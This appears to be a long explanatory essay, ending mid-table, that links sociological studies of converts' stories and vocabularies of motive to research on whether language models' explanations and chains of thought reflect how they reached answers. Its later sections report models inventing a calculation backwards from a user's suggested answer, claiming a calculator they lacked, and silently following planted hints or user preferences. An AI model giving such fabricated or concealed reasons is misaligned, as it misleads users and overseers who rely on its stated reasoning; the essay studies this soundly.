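Other researchers have taken such stories more literally. *An Analysis of Conversion Narratives of Jehovah's Witnesses* (2006) uses nine of them as evidence of how people's backgrounds affected their conversion. Some converts, mostly former Catholics, had grown up in a rigid Christian environment that they regarded as largely meaningless. A sceptic would reply that Witnesses can be expected to remember a Catholic childhood this way.

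### What a convert's story is evidence of

Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, gave a general reason for such scepticism. Snow had spent a year and a half observing Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members chant. The two noticed that converts reinterpreted their earlier lives to fit their new beliefs, and called this biographical reconstruction. One young man said he had once thought he could be happy without possessions, but had been blind to how miserable he was. A married couple said they had thought they were happy, but now saw that there had been barriers between them.

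The couple's story includes their earlier opinion of their marriage. If they believed at the time that it was happy, a wish to repair it can hardly have been their conscious reason for joining. The barriers may have been real, but the couple learned to recognise them only through their conversion.

Converts also tend to adopt a single scheme for explaining all kinds of events. Snow and Machalek thought this way of talking identified converts better than membership did, since people can attend a group's meetings without accepting its outlook. On this view, a conversion story is good evidence of the speaker's current beliefs but poor evidence of what made her convert.

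This is a problem for researchers who build theories of conversion from converts' stories. In 1965, John Lofland and Rodney Stark published an influential theory based on followers of the Unification Church. They concluded that future converts had felt more acute and longer-lasting frustration than most people. McKinnon objects that a story needs a problem for its ending to solve, and that almost anyone can find one in their past. The same person would choose different troubles to describe when applying for a job or petitioning for divorce. He also cites 1977 work by Max Heirich that strongly suggests converts exaggerate their earlier troubles.

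Even if converts remembered their crises accurately, their memories would not be enough to show that crises lead to conversion. If 80% of converts recalled a crisis, and so did 80% of similar people who never converted, crises would not explain who converts. Researchers have rarely made that comparison.

The evidence for the importance of personal ties is better. Rudy (1984) reports that emotional bonds and intensive interaction with members were the only conditions in Lofland and Stark's theory that seemed indispensable across ten case studies. A convert who says only that the teaching persuaded her may therefore be leaving out the friend who introduced her to it. She may still be right that the teaching persuaded her. The case studies can't show how many people made friends with members and never joined.

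Conversion stories differ between groups in ways that suit each group's beliefs. McKinnon describes neo-pagans who said they had always been this way, although most had previously been active in other religions. Born-again Christians in Malawi and Venezuela talked more about reforming their behaviour than about coming to believe, since most people around them already believed. These differences could come from how people tell their stories, but people may also really join different groups in different ways.

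To separate the two, a researcher could interview people when they start studying with the Witnesses, and again after some have been baptised and others have dropped out. If the converts had reported no more trouble than the others at the first interview, but remembered more at the second, the extra trouble would be part of the story they had learned to tell rather than a cause of their conversion. Warburg, in *Theorising conversion*, points out that outside observers rarely record a conversion as it happens, so researchers usually have only converts' later accounts. No such comparison by Beckford or by Snow and Machalek has been found.

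### Acceptable answers

The sociologist C. Wright Mills (1940), in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, had already proposed studying motives without guessing at what goes on inside people. He treated motives as the terms people use to explain their conduct when questioned. A motive is adequate if it satisfies the questioner, and each group has its own vocabulary of motives that its members accept.

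Mills applied this to observers as well. He imagined a medieval monk who writes that he gave food to a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God. A modern reader suspects that he was attracted to her. Mills attributed this suspicion to the reader's own society, where sex is a familiar motive and religious motives have lost influence. The monk may have been deceiving himself, but the reader has no more evidence about him than his contemporaries had, so the reader's cynical explanation may also be a cultural template.

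Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman developed this idea in their 1968 article *Accounts*. They defined an account as what people say when somebody questions their behaviour, and divided accounts into excuses and justifications. A person making an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it, while a person giving a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, at least in the circumstances. (This distinction is narrower than the earlier one between justifying an action and naming its cause.) The Zande who blamed witchcraft for his lie was offering an excuse, and his listeners laughed because their community did not accept it.

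Suppose Ruth resigns from an insurance company during a busy season to work for a church charity, and three people ask her why.

| Who asks | Ruth's answer | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | "My mother is ill, so I had no choice." | Excuse |
| A friend | "My manager was impossible. You'd have left too." | Justification |
| Her congregation | "I felt called to serve." | Justification |

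Ruth's mother may be ill, her manager may be impossible, and her sense of calling may be sincere. Ruth has given each listener the answer they are most likely to accept, and she would sound odd if she swapped them. Her employer might not know how to respond to a calling, and her congregation might think less of her for leaving over a quarrel.

Nobody can tell from these answers how much each factor mattered. To find out, we would need to know whether Ruth would have stayed if her manager had left or her mother had been well. If she resigned mainly because of the manager, the answer she gave her congregation is misleading even if every word is true.

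### When an acceptable reason leads to the act

Ruth looked for acceptable reasons after resigning, but people also think about what they will say before they act. Mills held that people often ask themselves how they could explain an action and how others would respond, and that the answers they expect can control what they do. He thought it reasonable to call such a reason a cause. It can strengthen a person's resolve and win other people's support.

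Mills's claim can be expressed with the same subtraction as in the experiments. Imagine 200 people who are equally unhappy at work. Half belong to congregations that accept a calling as a reason to leave a job, and the other half belong to otherwise similar congregations that consider it irresponsible. In the first group 40 people resign, and in the second 25 do:

*effect of having the acceptable reason = 40/100 − 25/100 = 15 percentage points*

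All 40 people in the first group say they felt called. About 25 of them would probably have resigned anyway, so the calling only gave them an explanation for resigning. The other 15 or so resigned because their congregation accepted that explanation. As with the students who named Tide, we can't tell from their explanations who would have done the same anyway.

Even among those 15, the explanation is more accurate for some than for others. One woman may resign because she sincerely believes that God is calling her. She gives her reason correctly, although her congregation taught her to think in those terms. Another may resign to escape her manager, having realised that she can now do so without losing her friends' respect. Her congregation's acceptance of callings helped cause her resignation, but she did not act on a belief that God was calling her. If she says she did, she is lying or confabulating.

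People can also decide against an act because they have no acceptable motive to give for it. If a tobacco company offered Ruth twice her salary, she might refuse because she could not defend the move to people at her church. Afterwards she would probably say that she disapproves of smoking. That could be true, but her disapproval alone might not have made her turn down the money.

Later sociologists were more interested in how people talk about motives than in this effect on behaviour. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) argues that Mills mainly wanted to study the vocabularies themselves, and that nobody had yet carried out his research programme.

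### A tool kit or a guide?

In *Culture in Action* (1986), the American sociologist Ann Swidler gave an influential account of why people's stated values may be a poor guide to what they do. She compared culture to a tool kit of stories, habits and skills, from which people draw different tools for different problems. They may keep the same way of life while changing the values they use to defend it. Swidler interviewed middle-class Californians about love in the early 1980s. In *Talk of Love* (2001), she reported that the same person could describe love as a unique and lasting passion at one moment and as the result of patient work at another.

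If she is right, it is a mistake to look for one consistent belief behind all of Ruth's answers. But Swidler thought culture does more than supply excuses after the event, because the skills and habits in the kit affect what people can do, and so which actions they choose. She also thought explicit beliefs guide behaviour more directly in unsettled periods, when people are learning new ways to live, as recent converts are. A new Witness may knock on a stranger's door because the movement tells her to, long before doing so becomes a habit.

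Stephen Vaisey argued in *Motivation and justification* (2009) that sociologists had focused too much on how people use culture to make sense of their actions afterwards. He distinguished between discursive culture, which people can put into words, and practical culture, which guides them though they cannot explain it. Someone might therefore justify herself badly and inconsistently but still have stable moral leanings that influence what she does.

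He tested this with the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed more than 3,000 American teenagers by telephone in 2002–03 and most of them again in 2005. In the first survey, the teenagers said how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. The options were doing what made them happy, doing what would help them get ahead, following the advice of an adult they respected, and doing what they thought God or scripture required. Teenagers struggled to state any clear moral principle in longer interviews, but the option they chose in the survey strongly predicted how they later behaved.

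The order of the two surveys matters, because an answer given in 2003 can't be an excuse for something done in 2005. But a teenager who was already drinking at 15 might have chosen the answer about happiness to suit her habits, and then kept drinking. Vaisey could allow for this because the first survey also covered the teenagers' behaviour, families and backgrounds. That makes it less likely that the answers only rationalised existing habits, though strict parents, for example, could still encourage a child both to choose God's will and to stay out of trouble. Only an experiment that changed the teenagers' moral outlook could rule out every such explanation.

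Vaisey thought the survey had detected something the interviews missed because recognising an answer is easier than putting one into words. He compared an interview to describing a suspect to a police artist, and a survey to picking the suspect out of a line-up. The comparison is good, but it also suggests how a survey can mislead, since a witness may pick somebody from a line-up that doesn't include the culprit. Similarly, a teenager who would really copy her friends had to choose one of four more respectable answers.

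Defenders of interviews also objected. In 2013, the sociologist Allison Pugh argued that a skilled interviewer learns from people's hesitations, contradictions and feelings as well as their stated principles. If a teenager says that everyone should decide for themselves but looks uncomfortable when describing a friend's abortion, her discomfort may predict her own behaviour better than the principle does.

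*Toward Defining the Causal Role of Consciousness* (2015) raises the separate problem that Vaisey's model leaves unclear what conscious reasoning contributes to decisions. This matters for Mills's argument because Ruth may deliberately rehearse what she will tell her congregation before she resigns. The reason she can state would then help produce her decision.

Vaisey's teenagers were also not explaining anything they had done. His results suggest that a moral outlook can guide behaviour, but not that people would correctly identify it as a cause afterwards. A girl who refuses a drink because of her religious upbringing might say only that she had to get up early.

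### Causes that are also templates

*Culture and social psychology* distinguishes the culture a person has absorbed from the culture in her surroundings, either of which might affect how she acts. Vaisey's evidence mainly concerns absorbed culture. Mills's argument works for both, because what Ruth's congregation will accept can influence her even if she privately doubts that God calls anybody. Bachrach (2012), in *Revisiting Swidler, Again*, argues that the two kinds of culture interact to shape what people do.

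An explanation can be both a cultural template and a correct account of the cause, so the fact that a convert learned her explanation is not a reason to disbelieve it. A belief that one has a duty to preach can be the actual reason for preaching, whereas a belief in jinn may lengthen an attack of sleep paralysis without making the jinn real. The timing matters because an explanation the convert learned after joining can't have caused her to join, although it may well be why she stays.

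A member of a congregation may know exactly why she acted and still do no better than the observer baseline, because an outsider who knows the congregation's ideas can give the same explanation. She is like the customer with perfect insight in the second coffee shop.

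## Language models that give a conventional reason for an answer with a different cause

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. That writing is full of explanations, so the model learns what people usually say when asked how they worked something out. If a user asks the model to explain an answer, it produces the explanation with a new computation. It may be able to use traces of the computation that produced the answer, but it doesn't have to, and it could write what a person would have written instead. As with a convert's story, the explanation may still be true, since a model that learned to describe long division from textbooks may also have learned to divide that way.

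An explanation that the user requests after the answer can't have influenced it. The model writes a chain of thought before the answer and then continues from it, so the chain of thought could have influenced the answer, but it may not have. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks whether Claude's written steps are the ones it took or whether it is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

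Language models are good at producing plausible explanations, but Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, warns against mistaking this for knowledge of what causes human decisions. Suppose a model predicts that Maria will turn down a bet and gives fear of losing as the reason. Even if she does turn it down and psychologists find the reason convincing, she may have refused because she was in a hurry. Wang cites research in which judges sometimes preferred models' explanations to those of paid human workers, but these preferences don't show whether the explanations were faithful.

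### Carrying the one

The clearest example of a model giving a stock explanation comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

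Schools teach this method, and anyone who had never looked inside the model would probably have guessed that it had used it. But Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had used two paths at once:

| Path | What it combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | About 92 |
| Exact last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | Ends in 5 |

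Neither result is enough alone, but together they leave only one good candidate. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 85 and 95:

*92 − 85 = 7*

*95 − 92 = 3*

The model doesn't literally do these subtractions, but they show why it doesn't need to carry. In the school method, the carried 1 raises the tens digit from 8 to 9. Here the rough estimate supplies the 9, and it only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 88 would have been too far off and led to 85.

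The model's explanation was partly right, because the model had used the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, which it had memorised much as children do. The explanation was wrong about the carrying, for which the researchers found no evidence.

The team inferred the two paths indirectly. Each artificial neuron in a model responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute model made of about 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features contributed to the answer 95. The substitute is only an approximation, so they also suppressed groups of features in the original model to check whether its answers changed as expected from the trace.

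When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The two paths are therefore a good but incomplete description of how the model adds.

The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features active, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

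Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add because training strengthens whatever internal steps produce correct sums. No text describes those steps. The account is convincing, but they traced how the model produced 95, not how it produced the explanation. The claim that the model copied "carried the 1" from human writing is an inference from how standard the phrase is. The model may also have treated the question as a request for a good way to do the sum, just as Swati treated a question about her stockings as a request for a good reason.

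Researchers could test where the explanation came from by comparing languages. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses many of the same features in English, French and Chinese. Suppose it also used the same features to add numbers in each language, but described whichever method schools teach where people speak that language. The explanations would then differ even though the cause was the same, as in the hypothetical coffee shops at home and abroad.

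### How far the example generalises

The example involves only one explanation of one sum, though the model also uses this way of adding elsewhere. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal article. The volume number was 36 and the journal had started around 1960, so the year had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

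But the researchers chose the cases they published because their method had worked well on them. They say it gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model does. These cases therefore don't show how often models' explanations are wrong.

Other models add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds using circular representations of numbers, like someone counting months around a calendar. Researchers have also found models in which separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds, which is closer to the school method. If all these models said they had carried the one, the statement would be closer to the truth for some than for others, and we couldn't tell which from the wording.

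Models also give wrong explanations of things outside themselves. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had models choose settings for a compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. The models could observe little of what made a setting work, and their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In a second task, where they could observe more, they explained the problem well but often failed to solve it, a difference of 30 points in the other direction.

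This fits the idea that a model relies on general knowledge when it has no access to the mechanism, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. But the two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, because they differ in many ways besides how much of the mechanism the models could access.

### Working backwards from the answer

A chain of thought can accurately record how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the square root of 0.64. The model's written steps used the square root of 64, and a trace of its internal computation showed that it had worked out that root. When the researchers suggested different answers in the prompt, the model still found that the root was 8 and always reached the correct result.

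They also gave it a problem it couldn't solve directly, which required the cosine of 23423. In one version it said that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The trace suggested a guess. In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards:

*4 / 5 = 0.8*

The model gave 0.8 as the cosine, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4, the answer the user had suggested. That answer had determined the cosine, but someone reading the steps would think that the model had calculated the cosine and that the result happened to confirm the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps led to the new one.

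The prompts were artificial, and the researchers largely expected the result. Still, this is stronger evidence than an omission alone, because the model left out the user's suggestion and presented an ordinary calculation in its place. It did so in text it wrote before giving its answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of models' hidden reasoning, cites research on models' internal activity, which found that some models settle on an answer early but go on writing reasoning. The order of the text is therefore a poor guide to whether the reasoning or the answer came first.

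### Planted hints

Tracing a single answer takes a lot of work, so most researchers use a simpler test. They plant a cause, check whether it changes the answer, and read the chain of thought to see whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that cues of this kind regularly influenced models' answers to new questions, but the models did not mention the cues in their reasoning. The shoppers who chose stockings did not mention position either. Turpin and colleagues also tested the influence of social stereotypes.

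In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to write long chains of thought, on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. They added six types of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information from an unethical source. Then they measured

*acknowledgment rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers that the hint changed*

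According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

An incomplete explanation and a false one count the same in the acknowledgment rate, so a low rate doesn't prove that the models gave false reasons. Suppose a hint says that the answer to a chemistry question is C, and the model writes three lines of chemistry and chooses C without mentioning the hint. If it used the chemistry as well as the hint, its explanation is incomplete. If it put the chemistry together to reach C, as Haiku did with the cosine, it has replaced the real cause with a conventional one.

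In another experiment described by Young, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model leaves out a helpful hint because it agrees with an ordinary solution, which can be presented alone, whereas a harmful hint conflicts with the logic and needs some comment.

### Results from 2026

Young repeated the test with 12 models whose developers had released them for anyone to run. Each answered 498 questions, which makes 41,832 runs if each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints:

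*498 × 12 × 7 = 41,832*

Hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the runs that contained one. Models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

Most of these rates are well above those of 2025, but that may not mean models have become more candid, because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is partly a matter of judgment. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

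Young also compared the models' reasoning with the answers they gave the user. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That is possible, but a keyword can also appear when a model considers a hint and rejects it. An answer that gives only the chemistry may also be a justification of C rather than a report of why the model chose it.

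Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 freely available models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails or browsing history. They put it either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's files.

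They then checked whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor it. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention, because a model might note that the user is conservative and never say that this affected the answer. They calculated

*silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)*

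If half the answers followed the preference and 60% of those stated the decision, silent following would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when it came from a tool than from the user's message. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although the evidence was worded identically. One possible reason, which Gema and colleagues did not test, is that responding to what a user says is a familiar part of an assistant's job, so the model has a ready way to describe it.

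Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by no more than 7 points. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference for seven models. With Qwen 3.5, it narrowed mostly because silent following became more common for user messages, rather than less common for tools.

These figures also need caution. Each issue had two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the evidence. They also used another language model to judge the texts. A second judge gave higher rates of disclosure for every model but confirmed the main differences.

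Neither Young nor Gema and colleagues tested the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their rates also measure only what the reasoning left out, not the reasons it gave instead. The traced cases of addition and the cosine are still better evidence that a model replaced the real cause with a conventional one.

### When asking for a reason changes the answer

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, show why asking for the reason first does not always avoid the problems of later explanations. They asked three models to answer as American renters or homeowners with a given party identity. The questions were about affordable housing planned either an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. The models gave only a choice, a choice followed by a brief explanation, or an explanation followed by a choice.

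For each model, the researchers compared the choices it gave alone with those it gave in each of the other two formats, making 360 comparisons per format:

| Choices that differed from the choice given alone | Qwen 2.5 14B | Phi-4 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | 20.6% | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| Explanation afterwards | 3.6% | 20.6% | 1.4% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 17.0 | 9.1 | 33.9 |

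In the second row, the explanation was written after the choice, so it can't have changed it. The differences in that row must come from randomness in the models' output or from the instruction to explain. They were so common for Phi that asking for the explanation first may have added only about 9 points. For Gemma, nearly all of the 35.3% seems to come from putting the explanation first.

The changes did not always affect the average much. Gemma's support for the housing fell by 0.36 points on average. About 30% of Phi's choices changed, but its average hardly moved because 15.3% of the choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive.

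The explanations also changed in content. When they came before the choice, Qwen's mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often, Phi's 34 and Gemma's 14. Cai and colleagues caution that counting words does not reveal a model's internal reasoning, so we can't say that reasoning about distance changed the choices.

A language model might support a nearby building project when it gives only a choice, but oppose it after writing that the building would be too close. That reason may faithfully explain the opposition, but it can hardly explain the support. Mills similarly argued that people may act differently once they have thought about what reason they could give.

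Cai and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of 843 Americans, but they did not compare the models' explanations with the reasons those people would have given. Such a comparison would show whether the models repeat the reasons that people find natural, but not whether those reasons actually caused the models' or the people's choices.

Wang suggests a test that comes closer to the cause, which is to swap the outcome and see whether the explanation changes with it. A researcher could alter the record of a conversation so that a model appears to have opposed a project it had supported, then ask it why. If the model defended the opposite choice just as fluently, it would resemble the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had not chosen. As with those people, this would not prove that its explanations of its real choices were false.

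## Whether language models know more about their own choices than an outsider does

A model that gives a stock explanation may have better information that it didn't use. To test for this, researchers need a case in which the stock explanation is no help. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created one by inventing 100 shoppers with random tastes. One, called Macbeth, chose between pairs of condos, and another, called Thor, between pairs of refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, which for condos included size and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. He chose the condo with the higher weighted sum.

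The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 of each shopper's choices. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and these examples showed the choices but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each shopper, and the researchers used these to calculate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they told a model to imagine choosing as Macbeth and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The model couldn't work out the weights from its earlier choices, because none of them appeared in the conversation.

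| Correlation of reports with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models without fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Models fine-tuned on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same models after more training, on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

Random weights make common sense useless. Suppose an observer guesses that Macbeth wants a large, bright, quiet condo, and these guesses have a correlation of .4 with his weights. A shopper with exactly the opposite weights was just as likely to turn up, and for him the same guesses would have a correlation of −.4. Over many shoppers, the two cases cancel out:

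*(0.4 + (−0.4)) / 2 = 0*

Common sense might have helped the fine-tuned models a little if they kept some of their old assumptions, such as that people like high ceilings. GPT-4o scored .10 without fine-tuning, which suggests that a little common sense remained, but far too little to account for .54.

### A stored fact about Macbeth

The reports were therefore more than a cultural template, but the models may not have observed anything about how they chose. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training the models to choose may have taught them to report the weights as a side effect. A model that has seen 50 of Macbeth's choices may have learned that he dislikes high ceilings. It could then use this fact both to choose low ceilings and to report a negative weight, without monitoring how it chose. The people who chose among homes and films may likewise have known beforehand what they cared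 about.

The models without fine-tuning had never seen Macbeth's choices, so they were not equally informed observers either. A fairer observer would be another model given the same 5,000 choices, presented as facts about strangers. If that model could report Macbeth's weights equally well, the accuracy would come from the examples rather than from privileged access.

The extra training on accurate reports did more than teach the models to memorise answers. The researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the shoppers and tested them on the other half. They also tested 100 new shoppers with no set weights, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what each character would want. On these, the extra training raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. But common sense could again help with these shoppers, because it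 guided the choices as well as the reports. The training may partly have taught the models to express ordinary assumptions more accurately as numbers.

Plunkett and colleagues compare their best results with the .80 that people reached when choosing homes. The comparison is inexact because the human figure is an average over separate people, while the models' figure is a single correlation across all the shoppers' weights. The people also had no training in reporting their weights.

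### One model as another's observer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already included informed observers in an experiment in *Looking Inward*. Models had to answer questions about their own hypothetical behaviour. For example, if someone asked the model to complete "Near the summits of Mount", what would the second letter of its completion be? If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". It had to answer at once, without writing the completion first.

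Before special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model, the observer, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour they tested | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the observer |
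|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Since each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, the difference can't come from one of them being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

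Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to behave more like another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, the retrained model predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have favoured the old behaviour.

This is good evidence that a trained model has information that an observer lacks, but that information may cover only what the model will do, not why. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then picks out the second letter. An observer can't do this, because it would work out its own answer. Similarly, a shopper who imagined choosing among the four pairs of stockings might correctly predict that she would take the right-most pair, and still believe that she would choose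 it for its quality.

The models' failures fit this account. They couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, presumably because a long text is hard to work out in one step. They also lost their advantage when asked how something would influence their answers. After training, Llama correctly predicted whether it would change an answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

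### Observers that are nearly twins

GPT-4o may predict Llama badly simply because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore looked for observers as similar to the model as possible. Some were versions of the same model trained from different random starting values. The researchers used 21 freely available models and gave them no special training.

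They tested grammar first, using pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gives every sentence a probability, so the researchers could measure directly which sentence it favoured, and by how much. They then asked the model which sentence was better. If it consults its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match them more closely than they match a near-twin's. In simplified form, the test was

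*self-access = match with the model's own probabilities − match with a near-twin's probabilities*

The answers were mostly correct, but they agreed only weakly with the model's own probabilities, and about as well with those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, on which word should come next, gave the same result. The models seem to have learned what people consider good grammar and to use this knowledge separately from whatever produces their sentences. Similarly, Claude described adding numbers by the method taught in school when it had used a different one.

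This means that a correct answer from an ordinary model about its own workings is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The finding is consistent with the results from hypothetical prompts, where the advantage appeared only after training.

The same problem arose with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan had a model write a sentence and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct judgment as a modest kind of introspection because the temperature had affected the sentence, which had in turn affected the judgment.

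Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would make introspection too easy. Suppose a nurse takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, but anyone could have read the thermometer.

They asked four GPT and Gemini models, again without special training, to write factual, neutral or crazy sentences at different temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their reports were no better than chance overall, and other models that saw the prompt and the sentence did just as well. The reports followed a sensible theory that high temperatures make writing odder, which gives the wrong answer when the writing is odd for another reason.

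Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computing or less. This adds a computing limit to the observer baseline. The limit matters because an outsider with enough time and access to the network could in principle measure everything inside it.

### Planting a thought

Researchers can also create a cause inside the model by changing its activations, the numbers that each layer of its network passes on as it reads and writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this to several Claude models and asked whether they noticed. To find the pattern of activations for "dust", he recorded a model's activations when he asked about dust and subtracted its average activations when he asked about other words. He then told the model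 that a researcher might inject a thought into its mind, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked what it detected.

He counted a success only if the model noticed the injection and correctly named the concept, and only if it did the noticing before it had written the word. This prevented it from working out the answer by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, with the injection at the layer and strength that worked best. It reported no injected thought in 100 trials without one. A true false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce such a clean record about one time in twenty:

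*0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

But even a 3% rate would be well below 20%, and the model would also have to name the right concept for a false alarm to count as a success. Injecting the same patterns didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the patterns had not simply made it more agreeable.

Lindsey didn't train the models for this task. However, models without the later training that turns text predictors into assistants claimed too often to notice injections when there were none, and showed no net ability to detect them. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 injections produced an answer that suggested it had recognised the concept.

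After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The injected pattern had influenced its words without the model reporting it, just as position influenced the shoppers without their reporting it. When the model did detect an injected thought, it often added details, such as that the thought felt unnaturally intense. Lindsey can't verify these details and suspects that some are invented.

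Another of his experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. Unlike most of the people who received the wrong photograph, the model normally identified the word as an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether the reply was its own, so altering that state was enough to mislead it.

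### A smoke alarm or a monitor?

These results are easy to over-interpret, because a model can report a change inside itself through a very simple mechanism. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must require privileged access, so that nobody could work it out from the input alone. It must also come from a representation of the model's own state, such as "I was guessing", and not merely be an effect of that state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold might always be right, but it would not be monitoring itself, because the message would only be an effect of its state.

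The condition of privileged access already separates most of the studies:

| Study | Special training | Privileged access | A simpler account of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | On the choices | Possible; common sense excluded | The model stored a fact about the shopper |
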